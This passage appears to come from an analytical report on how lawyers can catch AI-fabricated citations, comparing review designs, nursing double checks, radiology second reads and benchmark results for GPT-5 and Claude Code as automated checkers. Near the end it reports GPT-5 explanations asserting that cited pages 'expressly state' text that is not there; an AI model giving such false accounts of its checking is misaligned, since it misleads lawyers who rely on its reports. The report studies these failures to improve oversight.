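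Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models computer code to check for security flaws, along with notes that were sometimes false. One model's accuracy on code with falsely reassuring notes rose by 12 percentage points when it first verified each note in a separate step. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. Telling a model to be skeptical did not reliably help. Because the experiment tested language models rather than people, it is more a reason to test separate passes on lawyers than to expect the passes to work.

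Liu and Gao also found that the models accepted false assurances that the code was safe much more readily than false warnings that it was not. If lawyers behave similarly, a tick in the "exists" column could make them less careful on the later passes. Ehrlich's near miss with an invented quotation was of this kind.

A lawyer who makes three passes has to open many opinions more than once. At a minute each, two extra openings for each of 40 citations add an hour and 20 minutes. But the quick first pass can save far more time than that. If she finds three fake cases in the first 40 minutes, she can discard the draft before spending hours on its quotations.

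A reviewer who skips part of the check will probably skip the last pass, because it is the slowest and comes closest to the deadline. A firm can reduce that risk by having the reviewer read the two or three most important authorities in full before she starts on the rest.

### Short sessions and rotation

Limiting session length counters the vigilance decrement and verification fatigue. A firm might have reviewers check citations for no more than half an hour at a time, then take a break or do different work. Two lawyers could also take turns, so that one rests while the other checks. A rested reviewer would be more likely to notice the changed word in *Fox*, but the time limit does not direct her attention to any particular error.

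Mackworth found that people watching his clock did much better when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. European aviation rules similarly require X-ray screeners to spend at least 10 minutes on something else, normally after no more than 20 minutes of continuous viewing. Scheduled breaks probably help lawyers less, because they can already pause when they like.

A lawyer who works in half-hour sessions and spends five minutes on each citation would need seven sessions to check a 40-citation brief. With half-hour breaks between sessions, three hours and 20 minutes of review would take six hours and 20 minutes. She can do other paid work during the breaks, so they cost little, but the schedule wouldn't work for a brief that arrives at 8 p.m. and is due at midnight.

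A more serious problem with rotation is that a reviewer who has just found a fake case will be suspicious of the next citation, but her replacement won't share that suspicion unless she leaves a note. Without a log, changing reviewers every half hour would also recreate the confusion in *Lacey* over who had checked what each time.

Lawyers can get around a session limit by working through the breaks, and many would, because they would rather finish early than rest. Software could lock the review screen during breaks, but a lawyer facing a deadline would have good reason to resent it.

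### Planted errors

The prevalence effect suggests that planting extra errors in a draft could help reviewers catch the real ones. A colleague or a program makes a copy of the brief, changes a few citations and keeps a list of the changes. The reviewer knows that the copy contains planted errors but not how many or where. When she finishes, she sees which ones she caught, and the firm transfers her other corrections to the original. Errors are then common enough to keep her looking, and she gets the prompt feedback that lawyers otherwise lack.

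Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener whether she spotted them. The research behind the idea is fairly good. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most of them failed. Short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback did help, and the improvement lasted into later periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

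In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues had 125 newly trained American airport screeners search blocks of simulated bags in which threats were rare. The screeners then searched a block in which half the bags contained a threat, with feedback, followed by another block with rare threats. They found more threats in that last block than in the earlier rare-threat blocks. Some of the gain could be ordinary practice, and the screeners also became readier to report a threat, which usually means more false alarms. For a lawyer, a false alarm is a sound citation that she wastes time on or deletes.

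The practice sessions in these experiments had far more targets than a firm could plant in a real brief. If a colleague altered four of 40 citations in a draft with a false-citation rate of 1.23%, about 11% of the citations would be false, rather than half. A separate warm-up may therefore work better. Before reviewing the brief, the reviewer would check 20 practice citations, half of them false, and see her score. The practice set should include altered quotations like the one from *Fox*, because practice at spotting fake cases may not help her catch them.

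Planting errors in the brief itself lets the firm estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer catches a share *s* of the planted errors and finds *r* real ones, the brief probably had about *r* ÷ *s* real errors to begin with. A reviewer who catches four of five planted errors and two real ones per brief probably misses about one real error in every two briefs. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. It is very rough for a single brief, because someone who catches only half of all errors still has about a 19% chance of catching at least four of five. Over 20 briefs with five planted errors each, a measured catch rate of 80% would be accurate to within about eight points, a better estimate than most firms have now.

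A planted error could end up in court, and a lawyer who filed a case her own firm had invented would struggle to explain it to the judge. The warm-up carries no such risk. Reviewers can also learn to recognize one colleague's planted errors, or stop looking carefully once they have found the usual number, so the firm has to vary who writes the errors and how many it plants.

### How far each design has been tested

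A firm that makes only one change should probably require reviewers to log the supporting passage for every citation, and have software compare the quotations with the sources. Only this design could expose all three false citations, although the support for it comes more from reasoning than from experiments. For important motions, it makes sense to add the list of controlling authorities, because it can catch the omission that the log would miss.

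| Design | What it should catch in the example | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced source-opening with a recorded passage | All three false citations, if she reads the passage | Only proposed | People seldom open optional links, and miss errors even after opening the source |
| Source passage beside the claim | *Bourguignon* and *Fox*, and *Chambers* less reliably | Tested elsewhere | Online participants checking facts from articles |
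| Highlighting within the full source | Depends on what the software highlights | Tested in law, for reading speed and accuracy but not for catching AI errors | Law students reading complaints |
| Several AI responses side by side | Perhaps *Bourguignon* | Only proposed | An essay on interfaces for judges |
| Cognitive forcing | *Chambers* | Tested elsewhere, with mixed results | Choices about meals and reviews of AI writing |
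| Own list before the draft | The missing decision, and perhaps *Chambers* | Tested elsewhere, in a simpler form | People who chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion |
| Separate passes | One false citation on each pass | Tested elsewhere | X-ray images and AI models checking code |
| Short sessions and rotation | No particular error | Tested elsewhere | People watching a clock |
| Planted errors or a warm-up | Mainly *Fox* | Tested elsewhere | Visual search and newly trained airport screeners |

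## Does a second reviewer, human or machine, catch what the first one missed?

No single reviewer catches every error, so many firms and courts add a second check. Its value depends on how often the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two lawyers review an AI draft and each misses 20% of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second lawyer misses 20% of the errors the first missed, and 4% of all errors survive. But if they tend to miss the same errors, and the second misses 60% of those the first missed, 12% survive.

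The table shows how many 40-citation briefs would still contain a false citation at the two rates Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT models.

| Share of citations that are false | One reviewer | Two reviewers, unrelated misses | Two reviewers, overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | 41% | 10% | 27% |
| 1.23% | 9% | 2% | 6% |

The overlapping review still helps, but it costs as much as the independent one and does less than half as much good.

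### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Some errors get past both reviewers because one influences the other. A partner who sees an associate's initials beside a citation has a reason to skip it. Each may also take less care because the other is also reviewing, as in *Lacey*, where lawyers at both firms assumed somebody else was checking. Both also read the same polished draft, so a sentence written in the style of a Supreme Court opinion can mislead both.

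Keeping the reviewers apart removes only part of this overlap, because some errors are hard for anyone to find. Suppose 80% of the errors in a draft are easy to find, such as nonexistent cases, and each lawyer misses 5% of those. The other 20% are altered quotations, and each lawyer misses 80% of those. Each lawyer then misses 20% of all errors, and two lawyers working separately both miss 13%. A second lawyer who repeats the same check mostly finds the easy errors again. A firm would gain more if she used a different method, such as running every quotation through comparison software.

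### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, and primed if she already knows the answer and confirms it. A partner who reviews a brief with a tick beside every citation is doing something close to a primed check.

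In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 hospitalized children. The nurses usually did the double checks their hospital required, but rarely did them independently. Checks that were primed rather than independent were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing errors or their severity, according to the paper's conclusions as reprinted by IVTeam, a website on intravenous therapy. Double checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

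Patient Safety Learning, a UK charity, notes in its summary of the study that errors were fewer and less serious when nurses did a double check the hospital did not require. A nurse who asks for a second opinion because something worries her may get more careful help than one who only needs a signature. But nurses chose when to do these extra checks, so the doses they checked may have differed from the rest in other ways.

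Other studies have found modest benefits. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If the second nurse was the only difference, she missed about 71% of the errors that one nurse would have let through, a larger share than in the example above. The researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double-checking to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses.

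A hospital in Victoria, Australia, let one nurse check medicines that had previously needed two. According to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, reported errors went from five to four over comparable seven-month periods. That is far too few errors to show that the change was safe.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed this research in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*. They found 13 studies, according to PSNet (2019), a US government site on patient safety, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Patient Safety Learning reports that most of the comparative studies did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies are scarce, but defended careful use of independent checks in *Published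 Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. Both positions are reasonable, because a trial of primed checks provides little evidence about independent ones.

Simulations give a better idea of how a double check fails. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, staff made 29 errors that the double check could have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. In the other 15, the check apparently never covered that step. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

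A record of a second check is therefore weak evidence that anyone did it properly. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten these checks, makes the same point about completed paperwork. Sullivan & Cromwell's failed citation review can't be compared directly with either kind of nursing check, because the firm has not said what its reviewers could see.

### Two radiologists, one image

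The evidence from breast screening is better because researchers can count the many missed cancers that show up later. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. Taylor and Potts pooled the research in 2008 and found that adding a second reader, with a further opinion when the two disagreed, raised cancer detection by between 2% and 15% and slightly reduced the number of women called back for more tests. The way a team settles disagreements therefore matters, as well as having a second reader.

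Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested one way to reduce overlap between two reviewers' errors in a 2016 trial with almost 1.2 million women in England. Normally both radiologists read a batch in the same order, so they might both be tired when they reach the same images. In half the batches, the second radiologist read in the opposite order. The detection rate was 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A firm could ask its second reviewer to start on the last page of a brief at no cost, but should not expect this to help much.

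Hiding the first reader's opinion from the second looks more promising. Klompenhouwer and colleagues reported in 2015 that pairs of radiologists in the Netherlands caught a larger share of cancers when the second could not see the first one's conclusion, but these pairs also called back more women. Legal reviewers who can't see each other's marks would probably also miss fewer errors and query more sound citations.

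### A reviewer whose job is to find fault

Adversarial second review is a check by someone whose task is to find what is wrong with the draft, not to approve it. A firm could run it like this:

1. A lawyer who did not work on the brief gets a clean copy, without the first reviewer's log, initials or comments.
2. She works from the sources, opening each authority in a legal database and comparing it with the sentence that cites it.
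3. She names the three weakest citations and writes what an opponent would say about each, even if she thinks all three can stay.
4. The partner in charge compares her findings with the first reviewer's log and settles any differences.

Because the compulsory list makes the reviewer rank the citations, she has to know something about each one before she can finish. Without it, she could write "no problems found" and stop whenever she liked.

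The best-known support comes from research on devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against a proposal. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students work on a strategy problem. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also favored devil's advocacy over simply taking an expert's advice. But Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in 2001 that a devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than someone who really disagreed, so a lawyer assigned the role may raise perfunctory objections.

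Those groups were making decisions, not looking for errors in a text. Scientific peer review is a closer comparison, because a reviewer is supposed to find fault and usually works alone. In a study published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* papers that each contained nine major planted errors. The reviewers found no more than about three per paper on average, and training made little difference. Asking reviewers to criticize a text is evidently not enough to make them catch most of its errors, though these reviewers did not have to check each claim against a source.

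Red teams test their own organization's defenses by attacking them. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to news reports. The tests showed that the screening was poor but did not improve it. Controlled experiments on red teams are scarce. The nearest legal equivalent is planting errors in a draft to see whether reviewers catch them.

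Nobody seems to have tested adversarial second review on lawyers checking AI drafts. Opposing lawyers come closest in practice, since they want to find mistakes and don't have to trust the lawyer who signed the filing. They found the errors in *Flycatcher* and *Prince Global*, but wanting to find errors doesn't help if nobody opens the sources. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California case discussed in Verma's *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), the opposing lawyers apparently learned of the fabricated citations only after the court raised them.

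A second review of all 40 citations would cost another $1,000, while reviewing only the ten most important would add $250. The second review is most likely to fail for social reasons. A junior associate may list three trivial page-number errors to avoid telling a partner that his leading case is off point.

### What automated checkers catch

Software does not get tired or worry about offending a partner, which could make it a useful second reviewer. Steven Feldman's account of three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher* reflects poorly on the method, but benchmarks are a fairer test.

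LePhantomCite is the collection of brief excerpts with planted errors that Liu and colleagues built. They gave GPT-5 access to CourtListener and the web, and allowed it up to 30 steps per excerpt. It reached 84.4% recall, meaning that it flagged that share of the real errors, and an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 combines recall (*R*) with precision (*P*), the share of flags that are real errors:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

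The paper reports a precision of 40.8%, so roughly six out of ten flags were false alarms. Calculating precision from F1 and recall (*R*) gives a matching result, F1 × *R* ÷ (2*R* − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 41%.

The unit scored is a segment of text, such as a reference, a quotation or a statement of a holding. A flag counts as correct if it contains the planted error or lies inside it, so one citation can produce several flags. Based on the recall figures, the 390 test excerpts contained 314 errors. GPT-5 found 265 of them and raised about 385 false alarms, roughly one per excerpt.

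Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the newer Opus 4.8 model.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citations caught | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatches caught | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincites caught | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotes caught | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content caught | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors caught (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
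| Flags that were real errors (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

Claude Code has the higher F1 score, although it missed more than twice as many errors. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in five minutes, while a missed fake case may lead to sanctions. Lawyers should choose a checker first by its recall on the errors they fear most, then by whether they can tolerate its false alarms.

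The pincite result for GPT-5 is uncertain, with a margin of about 16 points either way, and an earlier blog post by Liu and colleagues put the figure at 18.2%. They blamed missing page numbers in free databases, not the model's ability. Verma's results suggest missing page numbers are only part of the problem. He gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the sentence. They caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When he changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Three legal analysts who labeled a sample agreed with his labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of these "errors" may have been acceptable citations.

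In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) report much better scores. They gave seven models the full text of decisions from New York's highest court, along with short claims about what each decision said. The best model accepted 3.5% of the unsupported claims, and the worst 19.2%. On average, the models accepted 15.4% of claims that the decision never addressed and 4.3% of claims that it contradicted. These scores may be too favorable, because an AI system wrote the claims, and that system seems to have been the best performer, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

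None of these tests covers the newest models on sale in autumn 2026. They also don't measure whether a checker notices when a draft omits controlling authority. Williams argues that no review of the output can reveal such an omission.

### Rare errors and false alarms

About 25% of the citations in LePhantomCite contained an error, far more than a firm using a good system should see. Out of every 100 citations, GPT-5 would catch about 21 of the 25 bad ones and raise about 30 false alarms on the other 75, or 0.4 per correct citation. If that rate stays the same while errors become rarer, the checker has fewer errors to find but the number of false alarms barely changes.

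| Share of citations with an error | GPT-5, real and false flags in 40 citations | Precision | Claude Code, real and false flags in 40 citations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (benchmark) | 8.3 and 12.1 | 41% | 6.2 and 1.9 | 76% |
| 6.57% | 2.2 and 14.9 | 13% | 1.7 and 2.4 | 41% |
| 1.23% | 0.4 and 15.8 | 3% | 0.3 and 2.5 | 11% |

These are rough estimates, partly because the two lower rates count only fake cases and mismatched names. Some of GPT-5's false alarms may also be real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs. The researchers examined the false alarms about nonexistent cases, mismatched names and misquotes, but not those about pincites or holdings. A commercial database would also help, but only 33 of the roughly 385 false alarms were genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find.

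A stricter prompt usually makes the trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms more obvious. When Verma told the models to confirm that the cited page itself supported the claim, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught 91% of the wrong page numbers in briefs, up from 64%. It also flagged 24.2% of the valid citations, up from 14.6%. In a brief with one wrong page number among 40 citations, that means about nine false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 would raise about three, but it caught 77.3% of the wrong page numbers.

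At five minutes each, 15 false alarms take an hour and a quarter to check. The greater danger is that the lawyer stops checking them. In an experiment Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, people did another task while alarms sounded that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most responded to about the same share of alarms as were genuine. With GPT-5's help at 13% precision, a lawyer who checked only 13% of the flags, and could not tell good ones from bad ones without looking, would find only about 11% of the errors in the draft.

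Doctors and pharmacists show the same tendency, often called alarm fatigue. In studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed in 2006, clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, which is how overriding becomes a habit. A law firm could reduce the risk by showing "no such case found" warnings separately from "the holding may not support this" warnings. A lawyer can resolve the first kind with one search and should not miss it among doubts about holdings.

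### Using several checkers

Another way to improve on one checker is to ask several models, but their misses overlap too. Demir and Canbaz tested seven models on 3,396 claims. Three or more models got the same claim wrong in 290 cases, and four or more did in 158. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, their accuracy scores imply that those counts would have been about 51 and about four.

Demir and Canbaz are still hopeful about combining models, because the seven models were all wrong on only eight claims. But a majority vote would have got up to 158 claims (4.7%) wrong, while the best model alone got about 3% wrong. A firm would do better to investigate every claim that any model flags, and accept more false alarms.

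The shared mistakes often involved claims that were true in general but absent from the opinion. One claim described an appeal as concerning "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident." The opinion cited the statute on that offense but never used those words, so under the test's rules it did not support the claim, though many lawyers would call the description fair. This kind of mistake is more dangerous with an invented quotation that states the law correctly, such as the one from *Fox*, because a model may accept the quotation on the strength of the rule without checking the exact words.

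A second model should not see the first one's verdict either. In Liu and Gao's experiment on computer code, false assurances that a safety check was present cut models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points.

### When the report comes back clean

A checker that finds nothing wrong can also make a lawyer less careful. In a 2004 study of mammograms by Alberdi and colleagues, people who used software that marked suspicious areas missed more of the cancers it had left unmarked than people who read the same images without it. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

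A legal checker can be especially misleading if it explains itself, because a lawyer who reads only the explanation may see no reason to check the page. For about two thirds of the wrong page numbers that GPT-5 accepted in Verma's test, its explanation included a claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. One explanation described a nonexistent sentence about reading statements in context on a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City.

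An unflagged citation may also be one the software never checked. In LePhantomCite, 37% of GPT-5's misses occurred because it used up its 30 steps before verifying the citation. Another 31% came from unreliable behavior, such as stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format. The software's report should therefore list which citations it confirmed, which it could not find and which it did not check.

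How much harm a clean report does depends on the kind of error. Suppose a lawyer working alone misses 20% of errors of every kind, and that her misses are unrelated to the checker's. Together they miss more than she did alone only if her own miss rate rises above 20% divided by the checker's miss rate. GPT-5 missed 15.6% of all errors, so slightly fewer would be missed overall even if she stopped checking. For wrong pincites, using GPT-5 would leave more errors in the brief if her miss rate rose above 42%. Claude Code found almost no wrong pincites, so with it that threshold is 21%, and almost any loss of care would leave more of them in the brief.

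She can protect herself by finishing her own check before she opens the software's report. But she would then see its flags close to the deadline, when she has the least time to look into fifteen of them.
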